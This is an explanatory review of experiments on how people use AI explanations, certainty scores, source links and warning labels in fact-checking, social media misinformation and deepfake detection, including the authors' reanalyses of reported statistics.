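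People used predictions with high certainty scores 16 points more often than those with low scores. But the researchers had set up the study so that both kinds were wrong equally often, which meant that paying attention to the score couldn't improve anyone's decisions. In a real tool, responding to the score would help only if higher scores went with fewer errors.

Participants reported using the evidence most often, in 67.8% of their decisions, compared with 51.8% for the explanation, 41.1% for the verdict, 31.0% for the certainty score and 20.3% for their own knowledge. These self-reports are rough, since participants in the verdict-only group reported using the explanation in about a third of their answers, although their "explanation" only repeated the verdict and the score.

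The record of what people opened is more reliable. All but three of the 208 people opened at least one document. People without written explanations were more likely to open every document. The explanations may have summarised the documents well enough, or may have made people less inclined to check them. The groups that opened fewer documents didn't make significantly worse decisions.

The design limits what these results mean for fact-checking. Participants who chose "do more research" didn't have to do any, so being cautious took no extra effort. The researchers asked them why they had declined the prediction, but the main results don't include a breakdown of their answers.

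The researchers also selected the evidence, giving participants two documents per claim. They removed the names of the sources and advised participants to treat everything as reasonably reliable. People in the pilot sessions had asked for the names. In the main experiment, some tried to guess the source from the format and language, and some took statistics as a sign of quality. One participant usually sided with the AI if the evidence had numbers from "respectable sources", although none were named. The experiment shows that people will read short, relevant passages placed in front of them. On the open web, they would also have to judge who wrote the passage and what it left out.

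### Trust results that don't add up

The trust findings need more caution. After the task, participants filled in a trust questionnaire scored from 10 to 50. Across all 208 people, those with higher trust used the AI's predictions more often (r = 0.425). But the paper reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups: −0.35 with uncertainty explanations, −0.17 with verdict explanations and −0.35 with neither.

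A pooled correlation can have the opposite sign from the correlations within groups only if the group averages are far apart. Here they are close, with average trust at 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 and average use of predictions at 51.8%, 57.8% and 54.2%. Differences this small can't turn three negative correlations into a pooled correlation of 0.425. Reversing the three signs wouldn't fix the problem, because the group correlations would then be at most 0.35, still too low to produce 0.425. At least one set of numbers is almost certainly wrong, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people who trusted the AI more relied on it more.

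The paper also reports that people with higher trust used explanations somewhat more (r = 0.26) and evidence somewhat less (r = −0.29). Both correlations are small and come from the pooled data. Participants rated their trust at the end, so it is unclear whether trust affected their use of explanations and evidence or the other way around. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Another described losing trust in the AI when its decision contradicted the evidence.

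### Links that few people open

Kim and colleagues' main experiment used links to external pages, as most chatbots do. They gave 308 people eight trivia questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI assistant answered each question either correctly or incorrectly, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once.

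| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first gap is negative because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, which is the same overreliance seen with other written reasons. Links lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with correct ones by about 6. The difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.002).

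Adding an explanation to the links raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. This complicates Warren and colleagues' conclusion that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have the evidence. In their experiment, explaining the verdict raised the use of wrong predictions by 4 points. That increase could be due to chance, but it is close to the 4.6 points that Kim and colleagues found for explanations without links. We can conclude only that any such effect in Warren and colleagues' experiment was probably not large.

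Whether links work better alone depends on the AI's accuracy. By the accuracy formula, links alone are better than links with an explanation if

(1 − a) × 8.7 > a × 6.5

which means that a, the AI's accuracy, must be below about 0.57. For a more accurate tool, the explanation's extra agreement with correct answers outweighs the errors it adds, as long as the designer cares equally about both kinds of mistake.

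Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link, while 45 opened at least one every time. Overall, participants opened at least one link in 22% to 28% of the cases where they had links, depending on the type of answer. They clicked slightly less often when there was an explanation, though this could be chance (p = 0.086). Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with health questions in which the rate was only about 7%.

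When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. They also took about twice as long, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the advantage may come from the kind of person who checks. Even after opening a link, people accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the researchers had found all the links to be real, relevant and generally accurate.

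Links can also influence people who don't read them. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had gone against the AI because it gave no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". People who judge an answer by whether it has links can easily be misled, because a chatbot can attach links that don't support its answer. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant sources might make a wrong answer more convincing, but they didn't test this.

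In Warren and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. Opening a box in the same window takes less effort than visiting another site, and the explanations there referred to the documents by number. People may also take fact-checking more seriously than trivia. The setting probably matters too. When Kim and colleagues watched over video as people used ChatGPT, the participants checked sources 63.8% of the time. People who know a researcher is watching may check more than people scrolling alone, so the rate in ordinary online use is likely to be closer to the low end of these figures.

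The trivia experiment also tested a cue that people can notice without clicking on anything. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The Brazil explanation, for example, began with "yes" and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't (p = 0.002). Si and colleagues' participants also caught errors by noticing contradictions. But only three questions in the trivia experiment had such explanations, and their wrong answers may have been easier to doubt anyway. People agreed with wrong answers 73.2% of the time when there was no explanation, so contradictions seem to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect without making people much more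 alert than they would have been with no explanation.

### Wording, speakers and conflicting advice

Source ratings are harder to assess because few experiments isolate them. The closest is *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o to write two kinds of explanation for claims from PolitiFact. Content explanations used only the wording of the claim, while social explanations used the speaker's name, job, party and fact-checking record, and the setting of the claim.

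One true claim came from Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, who said that no city in the state could quarantine itself without state approval. According to the content explanation, the word "no" was too absolute and the passive voice was unclear. The social explanation was that a governor should know the state's rules and that politicians have reason to be careful at a news conference. Neither explanation mentioned the rule itself, so a reader who wanted to check the claim would have had to look elsewhere.

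In the first study, 213 people judged eight COVID-19 claims. Each explanation argued for "true" or "false", but the screen showed no separate verdict.

| What people saw | Claims judged correctly | Usefulness rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 57.7% | – |
| Content explanation | 73.1% | 4.39 |
| Social explanation | 70.6% | 4.55 |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1% | 5.74 |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6% | 4.84 |

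Content and social explanations helped about equally. Showing both helped significantly more when they agreed, but was no better than having no AI when they conflicted. People still rated conflicting explanations as more useful than either kind alone, another case where satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy.

The 85.1% average accuracy may mostly reflect how often the explanations were right. Each of the 41 people in the group judged eight claims, so individual scores move in steps of 12.5 points. An average of 85.06% with a standard deviation of only 5.02 fits just one pattern: 33 people got seven claims right, eight got six, and nobody got all eight. If every pair of explanations had pointed to the right answer, at least a few people should have scored 100%. More likely, one pair agreed on the wrong answer and almost everyone believed it. That would also mean that two explanations that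 agree can be very persuasive when both are wrong.

In the second study, 231 people judged either COVID-19 or political claims. They read one explanation, answered, read the other and answered again.

| What people saw | COVID-19 claims | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.7% | 56.5% |
| Content, then social, in agreement | 73.7% | 70.2% |
| Social, then content, in agreement | 68.8% | 77.8% |
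| Content, then social, in conflict | 31.6% | 29.3% |
| Social, then content, in conflict | 35.4% | 22.2% |

When two explanations disagree about whether a claim is true, one of them must be right, so picking one at random would give about 50% accuracy. People shown conflicting explanations scored far lower than that, and 12 to 34 points below the group without AI. Gong and colleagues conclude that conflicting explanations don't improve accuracy, but the raw scores suggest that they reduce it. The researchers left the group without AI out of their statistical tests, so the paper doesn't show how reliable that difference is.

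The two studies differ in ways that might explain why the drop appeared only in the second. People in the first study judged each claim before they saw any explanation, so they may have held on to their initial opinion. Those in the second read an explanation straight away. The studies also used different recruitment sites. There were only a few conflicting claims, so the wrong explanation may have happened to be the more convincing one for most of them.

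The order of the explanations didn't significantly affect unweighted accuracy. When the researchers weighted answers by confidence, agreement between the explanations mattered much more for COVID-19 claims if the social explanation came first (p = 0.001), but there was no such pattern for political claims. They suggest that people use a speaker's reputation as a mental shortcut, which makes them easier to sway with the next thing they read.

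In written comments, some participants said conflicting explanations made them think harder, and others felt stuck. One said the social explanation made them a little more confident and the content explanation a little less, and that they still didn't know. Another wanted "concrete evidence", which neither explanation was designed to give. Si and colleagues' arguments for and against a claim contained facts that a reader could sometimes compare, whereas a speaker's record and an odd choice of words address different questions.

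### What professional fact-checkers ask for

Professionals want more than the interfaces above provide. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents about how they work and what they need from AI tools. Nine wanted explanations they could verify, nine wanted a process that someone else could repeat, and eight raised the need to explain uncertainty. Only three brought up faithfulness, which many researchers have studied.

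The explanations fact-checkers needed depended on the task. They asked for little explanation from tools that scan social media for claims worth checking, because a missed or unsuitable suggestion does little harm. For tools that look for evidence, they wanted to know the search terms, the sources checked and why a document was relevant. For a verdict, they wanted the evidence and reasoning behind it and the sources of any uncertainty.

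They also used links differently from the people answering trivia. One American journalist said that if a tool listed sources, "I would still click through to each of those sources" to make sure they supported what the AI had written. Some chose free tools over paid ones so that readers could repeat the check themselves. The public may not check sources this thoroughly, but links are there to make such checks possible.

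The fact-checkers preferred primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics or the person who made the claim. A Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation". Automated tools often rely on secondary sources such as news articles, Wikipedia and existing fact-checks. They tend to assess documents one at a time, as Aletheia does when it labels each web page as supporting or refuting a claim. Fact-checkers compare sources, looking at the method, the period covered and whether someone has edited the data. A tool could count ten web pages that repeat one press release as ten pieces of support, but a fact-checker would count them as one.

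Fact-checkers need AI tools to explain their uncertainty, and a percentage doesn't do that. Some fact-checkers got conflicting certainty scores from different AI tools and ran several more tools to resolve the conflict. A sentence naming the disputed fact would give them something to investigate, as long as the dispute is real and doesn't come from a fragment cut from a longer sentence.

When published documents can't settle a claim, fact-checkers contact officials or academics, as the Ukrainian journalist did when she asked environmental experts whether a figure was realistic. A tool can't easily do this, but it could recognise that the documents are insufficient and name the missing information. In Warren and colleagues' later experiment, clicking a "do more research" button ended the task. Fact-checkers would still have to do that research, so a list of what is missing would be more useful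 to them than a low certainty score.

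## Labels and warnings on social media posts

Professional fact-checkers set out to learn whether a claim is true. People scrolling through a feed usually have something else in mind, and they see a warning label only briefly on the way to the next post. The reasons for the label often sit behind a link. Platforms also care whether people pass a post on, which depends only partly on whether they believe it. (In Lim and Perrault's experiment, explanations that changed people's judgments had no clear effect on sharing.)

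### Placement, wording and named sources

*More Than Just Warnings* (Tang, Rohles and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to place a warning. A contextual warning sits on or beside the post, as on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. An interstitial warning covers the post until the user clicks through it, as X has done. Contextual warnings are easy to ignore. People get used to them, and a few mistaken ones make people sceptical of the rest. Clicking for more information sometimes leads only to the platform's general rules, and people tend to avoid explanations they expect to contradict their views.

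Colour and wording affect whether people notice a warning at all. Tang and colleagues cite research by Guo in which bright colours and explicit wording about the particular post drew more attention than general warnings. The wording also affects discernment. In an experiment by Clayton and colleagues, which Epstein and colleagues summarise, labels on individual headlines lowered belief in false news more than a general warning about misinformation did. The general warning also made people doubt true headlines. (A label such as "AI-generated" is different again, because it concerns a post's origin and the post may still be true.)

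Many labels also name who disputes the post. Bikoff, writing for Indiana University, describes an experiment with four such sources: fact-checkers, the news media, the general public and AI. The effect on people's willingness to share varied by source, demographic group and political orientation. According to Epstein and colleagues, labels citing fact-checkers or the news media changed sharing the most, while AI was among the least effective sources. They suggest that familiarity may explain part of this, since people have seen fact-checkers' labels before and have some idea how accurate they are.

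### A fact-checker's warning and an algorithm's

*Trust It or Not* (Seo, Xiong and Lee, 2019) compared warnings attributed to fact-checkers with warnings attributed to an algorithm. In the first experiment, 552 people saw political headlines formatted as Facebook posts, half of them fake. Every fake headline had a warning, except in a control group that saw none. One warning read "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact.com". Another cited "a Machine Learning Algorithm", and a third added that the algorithm had 97% accuracy. The researchers made up the algorithm and its accuracy figure.

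They measured discernment with a statistic from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of fake headlines that a person calls fake, F is the share of real headlines they call fake, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Someone who calls 84% of fake headlines and 50% of real ones fake has a d′ of about 1. A less suspicious person who calls 69% of fake headlines and 31% of real ones fake has about the same d′. A warning that only makes people more suspicious therefore does not change d′.

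| Warning on the fake headlines | Fake headlines judged fake | Real headlines judged real | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: none | 72.6% | 39.7% | 1.17 |
| Fact-checkers | 79.2% | 45.1% | 1.37 |
| Algorithm | 71.7% | 38.4% | 1.12 |
| Algorithm with 97% accuracy | 74.5% | 39.7% | 1.34 |
| Experiment 2: none | 70.1% | 44.8% | 1.20 |
| Fact-checkers | 73.9% | 42.5% | 1.33 |
| Algorithm | 73.8% | 39.8% | 1.26 |
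| Algorithm with bar graph | 78.3% | 43.0% | 1.41 |

In the first experiment, the fact-checkers' warning raised the overall share of correct judgments from 56.2% to 62% (p = 0.015), and neither algorithm warning made a significant difference. The gain was about as large as the drop in "unsure" answers, so the warning seems mainly to have helped people who couldn't decide. People also recognised more real headlines, probably because headlines without a warning looked safe.

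The evidence favoring fact-checkers over algorithms is weaker on d′. It was almost as high with the warning that included the 97% figure as with the fact-checkers' warning, and neither warning differed significantly from no warning (p = 0.135 and p = 0.073, respectively).

For the second experiment, with 624 new participants, Seo and colleagues removed the news outlet's name from every headline because most participants in the first experiment had relied on it. The fact-checkers' warning no longer helped significantly. They also added a version of the algorithm warning with three bars showing the reliability of the source, the truthfulness of the content and that of the picture or video. This was the only warning that raised d′ significantly above the control group's (p = 0.048).

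Seo and colleagues conclude that a transparent algorithm is critical to helping people detect fake news, but they didn't compare the graph with the plain algorithm warning, the control that gives only a verdict. The two d′ values differ by 0.15, and the spread implied by their published tests suggests a p-value of about 0.16 for that difference. The graph may also have helped for a reason that has little to do with transparency, since one of its bars rated the source, which the researchers had removed from the headlines.

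Trust did not vary with performance. Only 11.9% of the people who saw the graph reported a lot or a great deal of trust in the warning, compared with 30.6% of those who saw the fact-checkers' warning.

The labels marked every fake headline and no real ones, so anyone who followed them would have judged every headline correctly. People fell far short of that with every type of warning. While the warnings were on screen, they didn't significantly change how many headlines people were willing to share in either experiment. They did help people detect fake headlines, but this improvement disappeared once people moved on to unlabelled headlines in the same session.

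### Explaining how the system works

Epstein and colleagues did find an effect on sharing. In their study, 1,473 Americans rated from 1 to 6 how likely they were to share each of 20 headlines, half of them false. The labels supposedly came from a system that combined AI with ratings from ordinary users, and again they marked every false headline and no true one. One group also saw an explanation of the system on each label.

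Without labels, people's intention to share was 0.27 points higher for true headlines than for false ones, a gap called sharing discernment. A label without an explanation widened the gap by 0.135 points (p = 0.019), and a label with an explanation widened it by 0.217 points (p < 0.001). The effect was about 1.6 times as large with the explanation, but the difference between the two labels could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Epstein and colleagues therefore describe the evidence for adding an explanation as directional and ask for a larger study.

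The published estimates also suggest that nearly all of the explanation's additional benefit came from true headlines, which had no label. This assumes that the statistical model counts false headlines as 0 and true ones as 1, as is usual, in which case both labels lowered the intention to share false headlines by about 0.16 points. People who knew how the system worked may have had more confidence in the posts it left unlabeled.

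Epstein and colleagues measured trust in the labeling system with six questions about its ability, benevolence and integrity. Trust was no higher with the explanation than without it (p = 0.33), and among more attentive people it was, if anything, slightly lower. People did find the explained labels marginally more informative. The trust results count against the common theory that explanations make people follow a system by raising their trust in it, although it is uncertain whether the explanations had any benefit.

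Attention may matter more. Some people in the labelled groups said afterwards that they hadn't seen a warning, and several people in the control group remembered one that hadn't been there. This was in a survey, where people presumably concentrate more than they do on a feed. The explanation tended to help attentive people more, but that result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Compared with the label alone, the explanation also helped more among people who were older, more conservative, less educated or less inclined to reflective thinking.

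Epstein and colleagues compare their result with a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues on requests between people. For a small request, an empty reason worked as well as a real one, and the quality of the reason mattered only when the stakes were higher. Sharing a post probably feels like a small decision to most people. Researchers would need another group, whose labels had an equally long but empty explanation, to find out whether the content of Epstein and colleagues' explanation mattered.

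### What a missing label implies

In both of these studies, an unlabelled headline was always true. Platforms check only a small portion of posts, so many false posts on a real feed have no label. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) shows that people may take a missing label as a sign that a post has passed a check.

Their argument starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose fact-checkers make no mistakes (the published model allows for some). Let p be the user's initial belief that a post is true, and k the share of false posts that the user thinks fact-checkers have caught. Then

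P(true | no label) = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − k)]

If a user thinks a post has a 50% chance of being true (p = 0.5) and that fact-checkers label half of all false posts (k = 0.5), seeing no label raises the user's belief that the post is true to 67%. If the user thinks fact-checkers catch only one false post in twenty, the belief rises to just 51%. The effect therefore depends on how thorough people think the checking is. If the platform also marks the true posts it has checked, a missing label on a post only means that nobody has checked it, and the belief stays at p.

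In the first study, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For one group, half of the false headlines had a small tag, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", of the kind Facebook had used. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate). In this group, false headlines averaged 0.187 with a tag and 0.229 without one, compared with 0.220 in the control group. True headlines, which had no tags, averaged 0.542 in this group and 0.530 in the control group. This increase in ratings for untagged headlines, called the implied truth effect, was about a third as large as the decrease for tagged ones. When the researchers asked some of the participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

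The second study used a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture and asked people whether they would share each headline. It included only the 1,568 people who sometimes share political content.

- People were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines in the control group.
- With a "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines, they were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped ones.
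- When three-quarters of the true headlines also had a "TRUE" stamp, people were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than the control group was.

The much larger effects don't prove that a red stamp works better than a grey tag, because the studies also differed in their outcomes, participants and instructions. People in the second study read beforehand that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, so it was reasonable to trust a headline more because it had no stamp, but this also increased trust in the four that were false.

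Whether partial labelling does more harm than good depends on what share of false posts the platform labels. In the second study, a stamp lowered sharing by 13.7 points and a missing stamp raised it by 6.4. If these effects were the same at every level of coverage, labelling would reduce the total sharing of false posts only when the platform labelled more than about 32% of them. But the 6.4-point increase should be smaller when people know that the platform checks very little, so the real threshold is probably lower. AI can label far more posts than human fact-checkers can, but the false posts it missed would then seem more credible.

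Pennycook and colleagues also tested for a backfire effect, in which people hold more firmly to a false story that suits their politics once someone disputes it. Instead, the "FALSE" stamp reduced willingness to share false headlines more when they suited people's politics (from 33.7% to 16.7%) than when they did not (from 26.0% to 14.7%).

### Percentages, short reasons and notes

Many misleading posts are partly true, which a "FALSE" label can't convey. Tang and colleagues tested finer-grained assessments with 537 people. Each person read one health post, rated it from −10 (certainly false) to +10 (certainly true), saw an AI assistant's assessment and rated the post again. Half of the assessments were a plain "true" or "false", and the others included a pie chart with a probability, such as 80% true and 20% false. The assistant's assessments always favored the correct answer.

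Each assessment had three short reasons below it. Some people read reasons about the content: whether the claim matched scientific databases, whether the writing style was typical of misinformation, and how emotional the language was. Others read reasons about the context: the source's reputation, the account's history, and the likes and shares.

People changed their ratings by 3.36 points on average when the assistant leaned towards false and by 1.76 when it leaned towards true. They had mostly found the posts believable at first, so a verdict of "false" could change their ratings more. The pie chart made no significant difference to how much people changed their ratings (p = 0.145), though they found it more informative than the plain verdict and were more eager to use such a system. Reasons about the content seemed more informative than reasons about the context, but the two kinds didn't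 differ significantly in their effect on trust or ratings.

Tang and colleagues also conclude that percentages help people form nuanced opinions. Their main statistical support is that higher probabilities were associated with larger changes in rating when the assistant leaned towards true (p = 0.006), but not when it leaned towards false (p = 0.66). They describe this as an analysis of the people who saw percentages, but the degrees of freedom in the two tests correspond to 258 and 279 people, which add up to all 537 participants. The tests therefore seem to include people who saw only "true" or "false", which makes the result hard to interpret. Participants' comments are easier to interpret. One person thought that 60% true was "almost like a 50% 50%" and would have paid more attention to 80%.

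Every participant saw reasons, so the experiment doesn't show what the reasons added to the verdict. This also matters when a platform is deciding whether to replace bare flags with notes that explain what is wrong, like X's Community Notes. Facebook announced a similar change in 2025.

Some research favours explanatory notes over bare flags. Kirchner and Reuter, cited by Tang and colleagues, found that adding an explanation was the most effective form of warning. Hartwig and colleagues argue that clear reasons can build trust and reduce reactance, the urge to resist being told what to think. With a bare flag, readers also have to accept the labeller's authority, which may be a particular problem when the labeller is an AI. *AI Claims Authority* (Chen, Dai and Mou, 2026) compared evidence-based and authority-based corrections from a human, an AI and a combination of the two. People found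 the AI less credible when it relied on authority.

The advantage of a longer note is less clear. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis that found detailed corrections worked better than less detailed ones, and a 2021 study by Martel and colleagues that found a correction's style, including its depth, made very little difference. Tang and colleagues cite another meta-analysis that found longer and more complicated corrections worked less well. These findings could be consistent if readers need to know what is actually true but gain little from further detail.

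Besides differing from a flag in length, a Community Note is written by other users, can contain facts the post left out, and often has a link. A fair comparison would have to attribute both to the same author and vary only the reasons. Tang and colleagues recommend putting a short verdict on the post and the details one click away. This would suit a feed, but most people in Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment never opened a link, so the most important reasons probably need to be visible without a click.

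### One AI label and many visible judgments

People on social media also see how others reacted to a post, and those others may have seen the same AI label. Lu, Li and colleagues (2022) recreated this in *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators on the Detection and Spread* with 538 people and 40 stories about COVID-19, half of them true. For each of ten stories, participants judged whether it was real or fake, saw the final judgments of everyone earlier in the same sequence, and then gave their own final judgment. One group had no AI, a second saw an AI's verdict before making any judgment, and a third saw it along with the other people's judgments. The AI was right about 75% of the stories.

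Correct AI verdicts made people's final judgments more accurate and wrong ones made them less accurate, regardless of when the verdict appeared. The majority view in each sequence shifted the same way. The effect didn't grow or shrink as sequences lengthened to 11 people, so the crowd neither corrected nor magnified the AI's errors. People's willingness to share real or fake stories did not change significantly. In a second experiment, verdicts shown at the start had larger effects when people could see others' judgments than when they couldn't.

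Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, explain with a mathematical model how one label can dominate a crowd. Each user combines three pieces of evidence: a private impression of the story, the AI's label and earlier users' public judgments. A source that is right with probability r has the weight

L(r) = log[r / (1 − r)]

Suppose users' private impressions are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time, which gives them weights of 0.85 and 1.73. If the label is "fake" and the first user's impression is "real", the label outweighs the impression and the user answers "fake". The second user sees the same label and learns nothing from the first user's answer, so they also answer "fake", whatever their own impression. A thousand users could all answer "fake" this way, and their agreement would provide no more evidence than the label alone. When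 people stop acting on their private impressions like this, economists call it an information cascade.

An AI that is right only 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so the first user follows their own impression instead. Early users can then overturn a wrong label, but also a correct one. In the model, such a crowd settles on the truth 89% of the time when the label is right and 62% of the time when it is wrong. A crowd that follows the AI from the start is always right when the label is right and always wrong when it is wrong. Following the AI from the start is better overall only if the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time, and that threshold rises if spreading a falsehood does more harm than missing a truth.

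Real people fit this model only partly. The 2026 paper reanalysed the 2022 data, in which people's own first impressions were right 51.5% of the time. Ideal reasoners would have followed the AI every time. The average participant instead gave the AI's label about half the weight of their own impression, which suggests considerable underreliance. But the label carried as much weight as about 3.5 other people's judgments when shown after the first impression, and 6.1 when shown before it. About 20% of people gave the label at least as much weight as their own view, enough to start a cascade if they judged first.

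Lu and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms show where an apparent consensus came from, so that users can tell independent judgments from reactions to one label. They also simulated two remedies. The first gives different users independent AI predictions. In a crowd that mixed cautious and trusting users, this raised the share of stories on which the crowd settled on the truth from 85% to 99% with a strong AI and from 77% to 88% with a weak one. The second sends a story to an expert when the crowd is slow to agree, which can be a sign that the label is wrong. It worked poorly in the mixed crowd because trusting users often agreed instantly, so the expert was rarely consulted.

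The gains from independent predictions are likely to be smaller in practice than in the simulation, which assumed that errors in different AI predictions are independent. Models with similar training data may well make the same mistakes. Users who learned that they had seen opposite labels on the same post might also stop taking either label seriously.

The model treats every label as a verdict without an explanation, and explanations are left to future work. By its logic, an explanation that only persuades would give the label more weight, so users would reach the point of instant agreement sooner. An explanation that pointed to checkable evidence could give a few early users their own reasons to disagree, and all later users would see that disagreement.

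## Explanations for images and video

When a post contains a photograph or video, users have to judge both whether the footage or image is genuine and whether the claim attached to it is true. Most AI tools for images and video address only the first question. They are designed to detect deepfakes, which are images, video or audio that AI has generated or altered to seem real. How much an explanation could help depends partly on how well people judge without one.

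### What people detect on their own

How well people spot AI-generated images depends heavily on which ones they see. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), participants judged portraits one at a time, some real and some made by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. They recognised 84.7% of the AI portraits and 85.7% of the real ones, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which reuses the data. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people got only 54% right on a set of hard Midjourney images and real photographs. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), accuracy ranged from 32% to 99% depending on the AI image.

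Newer generators don't always produce fakes that are harder to spot. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Participants judged about 57% of images correctly when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a 2020 model, and about 78% when they came from GPT-5. The researchers think GPT-5's faces looked too polished, which people notice without help, while StyleGAN2's flaws are small and local.

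Video seems to be harder to judge. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) showed 110 people 40 clips from each of two collections, and their accuracy was 63.3% and 59.5%. Most of their errors were missed fakes. Automatic detectors had scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on the first collection. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) found that crowdworkers judged 54.7% of the manipulated videos in one collection and 36.7% in another to be authentic, and wrongly flagged 22.5% of the authentic videos in each. All of these people knew they were looking for fakes. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports that people who had not been told were 51% accurate, compared with 66% for people who had been told in an earlier experiment, though the two samples differed in other ways.

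People's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Hashmi and colleagues' participants rated their confidence about 12 points above their accuracy. In the portrait experiment, the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.379, so more confident people did better on average, but many of them still did badly. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), 195 young adults judged four videos each. They were right about 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes, but were almost equally confident about both (3.57 and 3.56 out of 5).

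Chen and Goh also calculated a calibration error, the average distance between confidence and accuracy, which was 0.24 for real videos and 0.32 for deepfakes. The size of these errors means little because each person judged only two videos of each kind. Someone who was 75% confident and had a 75% chance of being right on each video would still have an average error of about 0.28, because accuracy on two videos can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The difference between the two errors is more informative, but it mostly reflects that people were less accurate on deepfakes but no less confident.

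Hashmi and colleagues also tested what people learn from a correct verdict with no reasons. After each answer, people were told whether the video was real or fake, and they later judged the same videos again. Accuracy on the first collection rose by only 4.68 points. People changed 27.55% of their answers, which means about 16% of all answers went from wrong to right and about 11% from right to wrong, even though people had already been told the correct answer.

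### Heatmaps over suspect regions

A heatmap colours the parts of a picture that mattered most to the detector. A common method, class activation mapping, works on a convolutional network, a model that passes many small pattern detectors, called filters, over an image:

M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

Here fₖ(x, y) is how strongly filter k responded at position (x, y), and wₖ is how much that filter counts towards the verdict. The program enlarges the resulting coarse grid to the size of the picture and colours high values red and low values blue.

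As with word heatmaps, the colour shows where the detector responded but not what it found. A red patch over an ear could mean an odd earlobe or a pixel pattern that no human can see. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021) addressed this by removing the fine detail that people can't perceive. When 84 people compared the new heatmaps with ordinary ones, 71.0% of their votes were for the new ones as the better match to their own idea of why the image was fake. But participants saw only fakes and were told they were fake, so the survey measured which heatmaps they preferred, not how well they could detect fakes.

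Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) measured how well people detect synthetic faces in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*. In their main experiment, 1,260 people judged 18 faces without help and then 18 more with a detector's verdict, a heatmap or both. One kind of detector had the usual training, and the other had learned to focus on the regions that people find suspicious.

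| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | about 56% |
| Heatmap only | about 56% |
| Verdict and heatmap | about 56% |
| Verdict only, ordinary detector | 59% |
| Verdict only, human-guided detector | 61% |

The heatmap didn't help on its own, and adding it to the verdict cancelled the verdict's small benefit. Boyd and colleagues also found that people generally agreed with the AI more often when they saw both. In the terms of the accuracy formula,

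agreement − accuracy = (1 − a) × (2W − 1)

If agreement rises while accuracy falls, people must be following a larger share of the wrong verdicts (W). The heatmaps therefore increased overreliance, at least on average.

The experiment's detectors were far less accurate than any tool people would choose to deploy, at only about 50% and 60%. The heatmap was a ten-second animation that cycled through the maps of ten models, which must have been hard to read. Two-thirds of the faces were fake, so a person who called every face fake would have scored 67%, more than any group scored.

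In a follow-up, Boyd and colleagues gave groups of 50 people verdicts without explanations from a fictitious AI that was right either 90% or 10% of the time. People with the good AI reached 63% accuracy. The published figures imply that they followed about 64% of its correct verdicts and 48% of its wrong ones, so they underused it. People with the bad AI followed about 45% of its wrong verdicts. They seem to have mostly ignored it, since people working alone misjudged about 44% of faces. When people were told the good AI's true accuracy, their own accuracy was 65%, slightly higher than 63%, but the difference could easily be chance.

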